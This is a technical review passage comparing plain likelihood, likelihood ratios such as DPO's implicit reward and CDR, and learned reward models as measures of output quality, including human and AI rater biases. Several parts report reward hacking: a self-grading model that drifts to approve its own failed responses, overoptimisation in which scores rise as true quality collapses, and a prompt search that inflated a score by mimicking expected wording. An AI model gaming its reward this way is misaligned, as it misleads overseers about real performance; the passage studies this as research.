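Self-checking is less safe when the check requires judgement. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model grade its own responses against a checklist of instructions, and the grader drifted towards answering yes to everything. By step 400 the reward had risen, but the share of instructions the model followed, as measured by fixed rules, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The reward did not use likelihood, but as with confidence rewards, the model could raise its score by changing the judge. Dash and colleagues reduced the drift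 by continuing to train the grader on examples with known verdicts and by penalising it for approving failed responses. When the grader was a separate model that was not updated during training, the same kind of checklist improved instruction following by up to 11.1 points.

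## Ratios of two likelihoods compared with learned reward models

Plain pictures, short answers and repeated phrases score well because they are easy to predict, and almost any model of similar data finds them easy. A density ratio removes much of this shared advantage by subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model q:

score(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

The background-model correction for pictures and DPO's implicit reward both have this form.

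### What cancels and what remains

For text, the score is a sum over tokens. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes the implicit reward as this sum and connects it to contrastive decoding, which searches for text to which a strong model assigns a higher likelihood than a weak one does. A token adds nothing to the score if both models give it the same probability, however high or low.

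Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the two candidate answers are "Sydney" and "It is Canberra, although many people guess Sydney." The log-likelihoods of these answers under a stronger and a weaker model are invented.

| Text | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" (the whole answer) | −3.9 | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| "Canberra" in the longer answer | −0.1 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
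| The longer answer's other words | −9.0 | −9.0 | 0.0 |
| The longer answer in total | −9.1 | −10.2 | 1.1 |

The stronger model assigns the correct capital a higher probability than the wrong one, but its plain likelihood ranks the wrong answer first because the correct answer has more words. Both models assign those extra words the same probability, so the ratio depends only on the city and ranks the correct answer first. Length normalisation would also fix this case, but it raises the score of text that repeats itself. Repetition adds little to the ratio because both models assign each copied token a probability close to one.

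Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other leaves every difference between the two models, including differences the user doesn't care about. If the stronger model also learned to write long answers, the ratio will reward length. The subtraction also discards how likely the output was under either model. A nonsense string with log-likelihoods of −300 and −320 scores 20, far above the correct answer's 1.1. Such strings rarely appear among a competent generator's samples, but a generator trained only to maximise the ratio might learn to produce them.

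A KL penalty towards q prevents this if it is strong enough. With strength β, the best generator is

π(x) ∝ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)]^{1/β} = p(x)^{1/β} q(x)^{1−1/β}

At β = 1, q cancels and the generator matches p, so the nonsense string keeps its tiny probability. In the earlier three-output example, p was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the starting model q was (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). At β = 1, the generator still produces C most often when the reward is log p, but it matches p exactly when the reward is the ratio. At β = 0.5, the ratio makes it overshoot p, to about (0.71, 0.25, 0.04). The ratio corrects for the starting model only if the generator starts from the model in the denominator.

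### When a ratio follows quality

Dividing the density of winners by that of losers removes the effect of how common an output is, as it did in the three-output example. Suppose a generator draws two responses to a prompt and a rater always picks the better one. Let p₀(y) be the generator's density at response y, and F(y) the fraction of its responses that are worse than y. The winners then have density 2p₀(y)F(y) and the losers 2p₀(y)[1 − F(y)], so

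winners / losers = F(y) / [1 − F(y)]

A response better than 90% of the others has a ratio of 9, and a median response has a ratio of 1. How common each response is doesn't affect its ratio, because p₀ cancels.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, proved a version of this for ranked lists of any length. They build a preferred distribution and a rejected distribution from the lists, giving each rank a weight in both. If the weights consistently favour higher ranks, a better response always has a ratio at least as high as a worse one's.

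They also proved that the tuned generator's implicit reward keeps the right order for any β, whereas its plain likelihood may not. For two responses next to each other in the ranking, let Δ be the gap between their rewards, and let b be the log of how many times more likely the starting model q makes the worse one. If b is positive, β must be no larger than Δ/b for the likelihood to rank the two correctly. In the three-output example with log p as the reward, the gap between B and C is 0.41 and q makes C three times as likely as B, so b is 1.10 and the generator's likelihood ranks all three outputs correctly only if β is below about 0.37.

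These results assume perfect training and a single consistent order of quality. In the experiments, a learned reward model supplied the rankings, so a ratio fitted to those rankings would reproduce the reward model's mistakes.

### CDR: a stronger language model over a weaker one

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CDR*, built scorers from existing language models without new training, a method they later renamed Dr. SoW. A response's score is its log-likelihood under a model that is better aligned with human preferences, minus its log-likelihood under a less aligned model from the same family.

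The evaluation covered 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, which has 2,850 prompts, each with a better and a worse response that people had checked. The benchmark's overall score averages accuracy over four categories. Each model's alignment was measured with ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions on which a language model judges the answers. Pairs whose ArenaHard scores were further apart generally ranked responses more accurately, and pairs with almost equal scores were close to the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

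DPO's theory suggests dividing a tuned model's likelihood by that of the version it started from. In series of models tuned over several rounds, dividing by the original base model's likelihood worked better. In the Mistral series, the base model scored 0 on ArenaHard, while the last two versions scored 15.5 and 16.7, which left little difference between those two to measure.

The evidence for this trend is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The pairs come from 10 Llama and 11 Mistral models, and 10² + 11² = 221, which implies that the count includes both orders of every pair and each model paired with itself. Swapping the two models just reverses every ranking, so there are only 100 distinct pairs of different models. Part of the correlation could arise because putting the stronger model in the numerator works better than putting the weaker one there, even if the size of the gap between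 them made no difference.

The pair of models with the widest gap between them did not always give the best results. All the ratios in the table use Mistral models: a base model, a version tuned on demonstrations, and a version tuned further on preferences. The last two rows are learned reward models.

| Scorer | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations over base | 67.0 | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 |
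| Preferences over base | 71.9 | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| Preferences over demonstrations | 77.2 | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| The same pair with instructions | 82.6 | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.4 | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B | 90.4 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |

Replacing the demonstration-tuned model with the weaker base model lowered the overall score from 77.2 to 71.9, mostly because the safety score fell sharply. With the base model, the difference in log-likelihoods also includes everything the model learned in the first round of tuning, which may obscure the preferences.

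With added instructions, the ratio scored 82.6, beating RM-Mistral-7B, the best reward model trained from the same class of model. Without them, it scored 3.2 points below RM-Mistral-7B. Another language model first sorts each question into a category. For questions about safety or about maths and code, both models in the ratio then receive guidelines and worked examples of good and bad answers before they score the response. Ordinary chat questions get no extra text. The instructions added 5.4 points overall, with large gains on safety and reasoning and a small loss on hard chat.

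Xu and colleagues designed the instructions around RewardBench's categories and chose a pair of models that already did well on the benchmark, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new data. ArmoRM, a stronger reward model built on a newer language model, still scored almost 8 points higher.

Several variants failed. The stronger model scored 50.0, no better than chance, when it was given the same instructions and judged the answers directly. Comparing one model's likelihood with and without safety instructions scored 82.3 on safety but only 50 to 58 elsewhere. Another variant, which also subtracted each model's likelihood for the response without the question, scored 58 with the best of more than 20 prompts.

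CDR needs no new preference labels, but it still relies indirectly on human judgments, because most of its strong models had already learned from preference data. The worked examples add a few more judgments. In the table's first row, neither model had learned from preferences, so that ratio is the closest to likelihood ranking from exemplars. It scored 67.0 overall and was barely better than chance on safety.

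### Tuning Llama-3-8B on the labels

The researchers then used the ratios to create training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 32 responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. They drew the other response at random from the rest, after a check to keep the two similar in length. They tuned the model on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares average log-likelihoods per token and needs no reference model.

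The table shows how often language-model judges preferred the tuned model's answers to a reference model's. AlpacaEval's figure is adjusted for answer length.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | ArenaHard (%) | Length on ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 22.9 | 22.3 | 596 |
| Demonstrations over base | 23.3 | 23.5 | 564 |
| Preferences over demonstrations | 39.9 | 34.6 | 571 |
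| The same pair with instructions | 40.7 | 37.4 | 643 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2 | 30.6 | 475 |

The preference-tuned ratio clearly gave useful labels, and most of the gain came without instructions. Labels from the model pair without preference tuning hardly helped. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, every version scored between 8.0 and 8.3 out of 10.

ArmoRM's labels did much better on AlpacaEval and worse on ArenaHard, and answer length may explain part of this reversal. When Xu and colleagues applied the safety instructions to every question, the tuned model wrote the longest answers, with an average length of 777, and had the best ArenaHard score, 39.4%. It scored only 30.0% on AlpacaEval.

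The stronger model's likelihood was not tested on its own, so the results show that some ratios work, but not how much the division contributed.

### Why the implicit reward is sensitive to wording

A ratio can also be trained directly on preference labels, as DPO's implicit reward is. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this implicit reward with an ordinary, or explicit, reward model. Both were trained from the same language model on the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward sums the log-probability ratios of the response's tokens.

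Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn an accurate implicit reward without learning to write good responses. Earlier researchers had suggested that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must do both. To score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, the model need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of e^{δ/β}. With δ = β, a model that answers correctly once in a billion tries could rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still answer correctly fewer than three times in a billion.

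One test used a puzzle that requires a route through a network visiting every point once and returning to the start. The implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. However, the model behind the implicit reward could not generate any valid routes.

Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on particular tokens. Suppose a model can give four one-word replies and trains on a pair in which "Yes" beats "No". If training multiplies the weight of "Yes" by e, divides the weight of "No" by e and leaves the other weights unchanged, the probabilities change as follows.

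| Reply | Before | After | Implicit reward at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| "Nope" | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| "No" | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward falls because all the probabilities must sum to one, and it ends up equal to that of "Nope". Razin and colleagues proved that this happens whenever training responses are one token long and the network's internal representations stay fixed. The implicit reward then has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of replies absent from training, however long training lasts.

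In the explicit model, each training step changes the score of another response y in proportion to

h(y) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where h is the internal representation, a list of numbers, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", the two scores rise together.

For longer responses, their analysis shows that training can push a paraphrase's implicit reward in the wrong direction. They trained small models on handwritten replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement, with agreement as the preferred choice. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, which means it reversed almost every ranking.

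The effect was smaller in more realistic tests. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
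| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse than explicit reward models on new wording but better when models trained on chat judged maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the second result to future work. They also found that explicit models separate good and bad responses by a wider margin, which can make reinforcement learning easier.

Removing the denominator did not close the gap with learned reward models. A plain log-likelihood trained on the same pairs is also fragile, so the implicit reward's fragility does not come from dividing by a second model. The comparison did not include a density model trained only on exemplars, which might be less fragile if the exemplars include many wordings.

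*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) adds that the implicit reward can fit noise more easily than an explicit reward model, because it can adjust a separate log ratio for every token at every position. When the researchers randomised the training labels, the explicit reward model's loss on clean test data stayed close to that of guessing, while the implicit reward's loss rose because it had fitted the random labels.

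### A ratio as a training signal for images

In Jazbec and colleagues' experiment, keeping the most likely images gave a worse FID than keeping random ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, had more success with a ratio, although they used it to train a generator and not to select its images. They start with two copies of an image model, freeze one as q and train the other, p. The model sees a mixture of real images and images from the frozen copy, and learns to tell them apart with

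probability that x is real = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The best possible classifier has the true data distribution in place of p, so improving the classifier moves p towards the data. This approach needs neither preference labels nor a separate classifier network like the one in a generative adversarial network.

Maximum likelihood training pushes a model to cover every training image, so a model of limited size spreads its probability too widely and generates some poor images. Training on the ratio of two likelihoods also lowers the probability of images that the model generates too often.

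The log-likelihood of an image can be in the thousands, which would push nearly every classification to 0 or 1 and leave almost no training signal. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by a factor β. With suitable weights on the two kinds of image, the optimal generator's density is proportional to p_data^{1/β} q^{1−1/β}. This is the formula for a ratio reward with a KL penalty, and it overshoots the data distribution in the same way when β is below one.

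Tuning lowered FID from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, from 1.58 to 0.97 on 64-pixel ImageNet and from 1.96 to 1.26 on 512-pixel ImageNet. Each round took less than 1% as many passes through the data as the original training. The method also lowered the FID of an autoregressive image model from 1.92 to 1.73. Without classifier-free guidance, a common way to sharpen samples, the tuned model still reached 1.79 with half the usual computation for generation.

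These are large improvements in how closely the images, as a group, resemble real ones, but FID does not measure whether the ratio would pick the image a person prefers.

### When the likelihood is only a bound or an estimate

Diffusion models add a complication, because Zheng and colleagues use a lower bound in place of each exact log-likelihood. If the bound for x falls short by g_p(x) under the first model and g_q(x) under the second, the computed score is

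log p(x) − log q(x) + g_q(x) − g_p(x)

The errors cancel if they are equal. This may happen often when one model is a lightly tuned copy of the other, but it isn't guaranteed. If the true score is 3 and the bounds are too low by 9 and 4, respectively, the computed score is −2.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, warn that such bounds can be too loose, and avoid them in a model that generates crystals. They define the target distribution as q(x)e^{r(x)}/Z and learn r from experts' choices between pairs of crystals. Z cancels in a comparison, so r(A) − r(B) is exactly the difference between the two crystals' log ratios of target density to q, and the method doesn't need to compute either density. It does need labels, because r is a learned reward model. They fitted r to quality-controlled expert votes, then used it to steer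 the generator. A blinded rater, one of the study's authors, preferred the steered crystal in 65% of comparisons, not counting ties.

Some few-step image generators provide no usable likelihood. In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) estimate the likelihood ratio from samples. They draw many outputs from the current generator and from a frozen copy, then measure how densely each set clusters around the preferred and rejected outputs. These density estimates replace the likelihoods in DPO's formula.

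Lee and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to DPO's loss as the number of samples N grows, provided that the neighbourhood width h shrinks to zero slowly enough that Nh^d still grows without limit, where d is the number of dimensions. This condition is hard to meet in high dimensions. With h = 0.1, Nh^d = 100 requires 1,000 samples in one dimension and a trillion in ten. For images and proteins, they therefore measure distances between features from a pretrained network.

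In a one-dimensional test, four kinds of generator came within a KL divergence of about 0.003 of the target. With two text-to-image generators, the method beat two other preference-tuning methods on automatic scores and received the highest human ratings. Its results changed little with the number of samples, so it evidently doesn't need accurate densities in high dimensions. The pull towards preferred images and away from rejected ones in feature space may help more than an accurate estimate of the ratio.

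### How accurate learned reward models are

Learned reward models are the baseline that ratios have to beat, and their accuracy depends heavily on the test. ArmoRM scored 90.4 on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is better for nearly everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a harder test in which four responses to a request differ mainly in style, such as formality or technical detail. Each prompt describes a situation that only one of the four responses suits. For example, a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits one prompt, and a casual explanation for teenagers suits another.

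The best of 24 reward models chose the right response in 70.0% of pairs and 49.3% of sets of four, where chance would give 50% and 25%. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the test items, so some of the errors may be in the test.

On the same benchmark, an explicit reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while the implicit reward of a DPO model with the same underlying network ranked 55.4% correctly. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' result for general chat.

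### Overoptimisation

A scorer that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still fail when a generator searches hard for high scores. Suppose the true quality of outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs correctly. It gives the remaining output a score of 10, although its true quality is 0. The averages under best-of-n selection are as follows.

| Candidates | Average score | Average true quality |
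|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

As a generator is optimized, its score keeps rising, while its quality rises and then collapses. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured this pattern using a fixed reward model in place of human raters. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true reward first rose with the square root of the generator's KL divergence from its starting point, then fell. During the rise, doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

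Likelihood ratios can also be overoptimised. The same paper cites work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, in DPO and in selection among finished outputs. Maximising likelihood itself causes a similar problem, because a blank image or an empty answer can score too highly.

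However, an imperfect scorer does not always cause a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward makes all the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. The effect of errors depends on whether they favour outputs that optimisation will find. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality could improve throughout, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

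In a recent example, an automated search for better prompts raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on how well its explanations matched the expected ones, without changing its weights. The gain came from imitating the expected vocabulary, and the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

### The missing comparison at equal cost

None of these studies compares plain likelihood, a density ratio and a learned reward model on the same generator with equal resources. Xu and colleagues used ratios and a reward model to label the same 32 responses per prompt, but they left out plain likelihood, and the scorers came from different language models. Razin and colleagues matched the training data and starting models, but measured ranking accuracy without tuning a generator on the results. *Beyond RLHF* tuned the same generators with a likelihood and with DPO's ratio, but both versions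 learned from preference labels without a separate reward model.

Equal cost is also hard to define. Computing a ratio means running two language models on every candidate, while a learned reward model means running only one but must first be trained on preference labels. Which is cheaper depends on the price of a label, the number of candidates and whether someone else has already paid to tune the stronger model.

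## Human ratings compared with likelihood

Developers who train a reward model on preference labels treat people's choices as the standard of quality. For likelihood to replace those labels, people should tend to rate more likely outputs higher. Researchers have tested this directly for text, and some have also examined how sound the labels are.

### Ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues were the first to measure human ratings across the whole range of likelihoods, in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it write 30 more tokens. A pool of 146 crowdworkers then rated 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

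Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09, or about −1.9 per token, and then fell. The researchers call this decline the likelihood trap. In the paper's examples, continuations with log-likelihoods of −14 and −23 repeated the prompt, ones at −74 and −86 made sense, and one at −229 was gibberish.

Fewer than 0.5% of the model's own samples scored above the turning point, so for nearly all of them, higher likelihood went with higher ratings. This is encouraging for best-of-n selection, but the 100 continuations followed many different prompts, some much easier to continue than others. The rating curve could therefore hide the problem Zenn and Geiping found, where likelihood separated easy questions from hard ones but not good answers from bad ones.

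A second experiment gives some reason to think so. The researchers discarded every sample with a log-likelihood above −58.09 and drew from the rest, favouring likely text. They compared this method with three common ones, using five settings of each, 48 prompts and ten samples per prompt. This gave nearly 10,000 rated samples and over 38,000 pairwise comparisons (counting each pair in both directions). At equal entropy, their method got lower ratings than the other three. One cause was the fixed cutoff, which removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

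They also paired samples that had the same total log-likelihood. Raters still clearly preferred samples drawn at a low temperature to ordinary ones, so they were responding to something that the total doesn't measure, possibly how evenly the log-likelihood is spread across tokens. For example, 30 tokens with log-likelihoods of −2 each total −60, and so do 29 tokens at −1.6 and one at −13.6, but the second text contains a token to which the model gave a probability of about 1 in 800,000.

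In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) accounted better for differences between prompts by estimating the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. They checked whether good texts had a negative log-likelihood within one standard deviation of that entropy. Five annotators rated each of more than 3,000 stories and news summaries, written by people or by models using several decoding methods.

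Texts inside the band got significantly higher ratings than texts outside it. The worst-rated texts tended to have likelihoods well above the band, and dividing log-likelihood by length did not change the pattern. This fits the idea of a typical set, but ordinary samples also mostly lie inside the band, and they got the lowest ratings in the 2020 study. Closeness to the average mainly helps to exclude repetitive and generic text.

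### Preference labels lean towards likely text

The turning point at −1.9 per token is higher than Holtzman and colleagues' average of −2.5 for human writing. This suggests that raters prefer text that is somewhat more predictable than what people usually write, although the two studies used passages of different lengths.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this preference in the labels themselves and called it typicality bias. They assume that the reward behind a rater's choice is

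r(x) = true quality of x + α log q(x)

where q is a base model, trained on general text but not yet on preferences. If α is positive, raters favour the more likely of two equally good responses.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They used 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings to estimate how well the difference in average log-likelihood per token predicted which response raters found more helpful. They also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for the difference in correctness. The odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the odds of being rated more helpful change for each one-standard-deviation increase in the log-likelihood gap.

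| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 | 1.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that a response one standard deviation more likely than its rival wins about 59% of the time. The full set has higher odds ratios despite its lower α because the gaps in likelihood vary more there.

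Five smaller base models, none tuned on preferences, also matched the labels in four datasets more often than chance, with agreement ranging from 51.6% to 61.7%. GPT-4 labelled one of those datasets, so the result does not measure agreement with human labels alone.

It is less clear whether α measures a bias. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and a muddled response is likely to be both less probable and less helpful. Length could also contribute to α, because the regression did not adjust for it, average log-likelihood tends to rise with length, and raters tend to like longer answers. *Verbalized Sampling* supports the bias interpretation by citing psychological research showing that people like what is familiar and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process. This research makes a bias plausible but does not show how much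 of α comes from it.

If the bias is real, tuning amplifies it. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised solution, with q as the starting model, gives

π(x) ∝ q(x)^{1 + α/β} e^{(true quality)/β}

Suppose two one-token answers are equally good and have starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the tuned generator gives them probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. The measured α cannot be used directly in this formula for longer answers, because it applies to the average log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the total. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would keep such a bias, and that collecting more preference data would not remove it. But in its experiments, some models trained on demonstrations became too varied, so not every kind of tuning has to reduce variety.

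### AI judges and probable text

Many developers now use a language model instead of a person to choose between outputs. Several groups have asked whether the model has a stronger preference than people do for text to which it assigns a high probability.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compares GPT-4's scores with those of human experts on 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. The table gives the average perplexity (lower means more predictable) of the summaries at each relevance score.

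| Relevance score | Scored by GPT-4 | Scored by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 8.42 | 7.53 |
| 2 | 7.53 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.42 |
| 5 (best) | 5.51 | 6.26 |

The experts and GPT-4 both gave higher scores to more predictable summaries, but the tendency was stronger in GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to score a summary higher when the original article was predictable. The experts' scores had no such link, so it is hard to attribute GPT-4's pattern to better summaries.

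Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, directly measured how much more LLM judges favour likely text than people do. They subtracted the human score from the judge's score for each text and correlated the difference with log-likelihood. The correlation would be zero for a judge that favoured likely text only as much as people do. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.38 when judging sentences written from data and 0.43 when judging grammar corrections, and for Llama 2 13B it was 0.17 and 0.21. On the first task, the bias was stronger for relevance than for fluency, which is a worse failing because a relevant sentence need not be as predictable as a fluent one.

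They reduced the bias by showing the judge eight examples on which it had been especially biased, along with the human scores. On the first task, this lowered GPT-3.5's bias score only from 0.38 to 0.32, but its correlation with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

The same preference may explain why some models favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) uses the Chatbot Arena dataset, which records users' votes between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with users in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other one. The researchers could not compute GPT-4's perplexities, but they could for six open models. Four of these favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written the answers.

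Newer studies show that likelihood accounts for only part of an AI judge's preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between answers in different languages. For the judge they analysed most closely, the correlation between preference and perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At equal perplexity, the judge still tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely shifts its preferences as a judge towards more predictable writing. Studying an AI judge's choices therefore can't replace testing how well likelihood ranks outputs, or vice versa.

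The evidence for images is more indirect. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) examines a similar bias in automatic image scores. To check the paper's test cases, six annotators chose the picture that better matched a description in 900 pairs, and most pairs of annotators agreed moderately or substantially. Because they judged only the match to the description, their choices don't show whether people prefer the more likely of two equally accurate pictures.

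### Labels as the standard for likelihood

If raters prefer likely text, their labels overstate how well likelihood tracks quality. Suppose likelihood were unrelated to quality, and raters preferred likely text as strongly as they did in the HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness. If the likelihood gaps are normally distributed, ranking by likelihood would still agree with about 57% of the labels. The base models achieved close to that, so their agreement alone cannot show that likelihood tracks quality. AI judges may share this preference, which could help explain the log-likelihood method's narrow lead over DPO in *Beyond RLHF*, where GPT-4 was the judge.

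Raters' bias toward predictable text strengthens the evidence for the likelihood trap, because they still gave the most predictable text low ratings. The failures of likelihood on protein measurements and on questions with known answers do not depend on human taste.

Other rater biases favor answers that likelihood scores lower. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, for instance, while total log-likelihood tends to favor shorter ones, so some of the disagreement between likelihood and labels may be the raters' error. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats length and formatting as biases that annotators can share, and a shared bias does not average out when more people vote. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a chatbot comparison site run by the French government, adds that an answer's style, its opening words and how fast it appears may also sway votes.

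Raters also disagree with each other. In the 2020 study of GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues had five people judge each of 150 tasks and found a Fleiss's kappa of 0.196, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, this means two raters agree on about 60% of pairs. If their errors are also independent, each rater picks the better text about 72% of the time, so a perfect scorer would match a single rater's labels only about 72% of the time. Under these assumptions, a scorer with 65% accuracy is about 7 percentage points below the maximum.

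Average ratings are more consistent than single labels. When two groups of workers rated the same 150 tasks, both ranked the decoding methods in the same order. But collecting many ratings and screening the raters costs money, and only 136 of the 550 workers surveyed passed the entry test. Replacing people with a model is cheaper but not necessarily more consistent. In the summary study, GPT-4's repeated scores agreed with one another less (0.587 on a similar scale) than the human experts' scores did (0.659).

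### Iced coffee, hot coffee and lukewarm coffee

Averaging helps only if the raters want the same thing. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people rating coffees served at different temperatures, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot coffee. For each pair of coffees, one of the two people is picked at random to choose, and nobody records who chose.

An example with three options shows what goes wrong. Two people follow the Luce choice rule with the probabilities in the first two rows, and each makes half of the choices.

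| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced-coffee lover | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Hot-coffee lover | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Density of exemplars from both | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Model fitted to the pooled labels | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The iced-coffee lover picks iced over lukewarm 71% of the time, but the hot-coffee lover does so only 7% of the time. When their ratings are pooled, lukewarm beats iced in 61% of comparisons. It beats hot by the same margin, so the fitted model ranks lukewarm first, although neither person does. The theorem that a reward model recovers a rater's log-density does not apply here because it assumes a single rater. A density model trained on coffees that the two people chose for themselves would keep both peaks, one at iced and one at hot.

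Dumoulin and colleagues got the same result with a continuous range of temperatures. They then repeated the experiment with language models, using two simulated raters, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The model tuned on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than a model tuned on either rater's choices alone. When a single simulated rater liked both lengths, the tuned model learned to write both. The researchers could separate the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same technique failed on the language models.

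The continuous version of the coffee example reuses the two-peaked distribution from the test of the theorem, with the narrow peak for the iced-coffee lover and the wide one for the hot-coffee lover. The narrow peak holds less of the probability but is about 2.7 times as high, so a generator trained only to maximise log-likelihood would serve everyone iced coffee, the less common taste. Adding the entropy term would make it serve both kinds, but it would still often give people the wrong one. Lukewarm coffee might be a sensible compromise for a café that can serve only one drink. To please both customers, either kind of model needs information about who is ordering, for example in the prompt.

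### What labels can express and exemplars cannot

Each preference label includes a rejected output. Exemplars show only what people accept, so they do not show whether an absent output is bad or merely uncommon. For example, a density model may assign low likelihood to both an insult and an original metaphor if neither appears in the exemplars. A single human comparison of the two would show which one the rater prefers.

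Human raters can also prefer output that is better than any existing example. Zhang and colleagues note that people make errors that an ideal model would not imitate, and that a standard based on human judgment allows for output better than what people produce. A density model can favor such output only in some cases. If errors in the exemplars are scattered at random, the most likely text may be free of them, as in the example of misspelled stories. But if most of the exemplars share a fault, such as burying the main point in the last paragraph, the model will assign a lower likelihood to a text that corrects it.

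Raters sometimes prefer a model's output to the human example. In Meister and colleagues' study, the human-written text came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%, so raters put at least one machine-written text above it in the remaining 37%. Preference labels can record such judgements and so change what the generator is trained towards. Raters can keep comparing new outputs as the generator improves, whereas a frozen scoring model keeps pulling the generator back towards the original exemplars.
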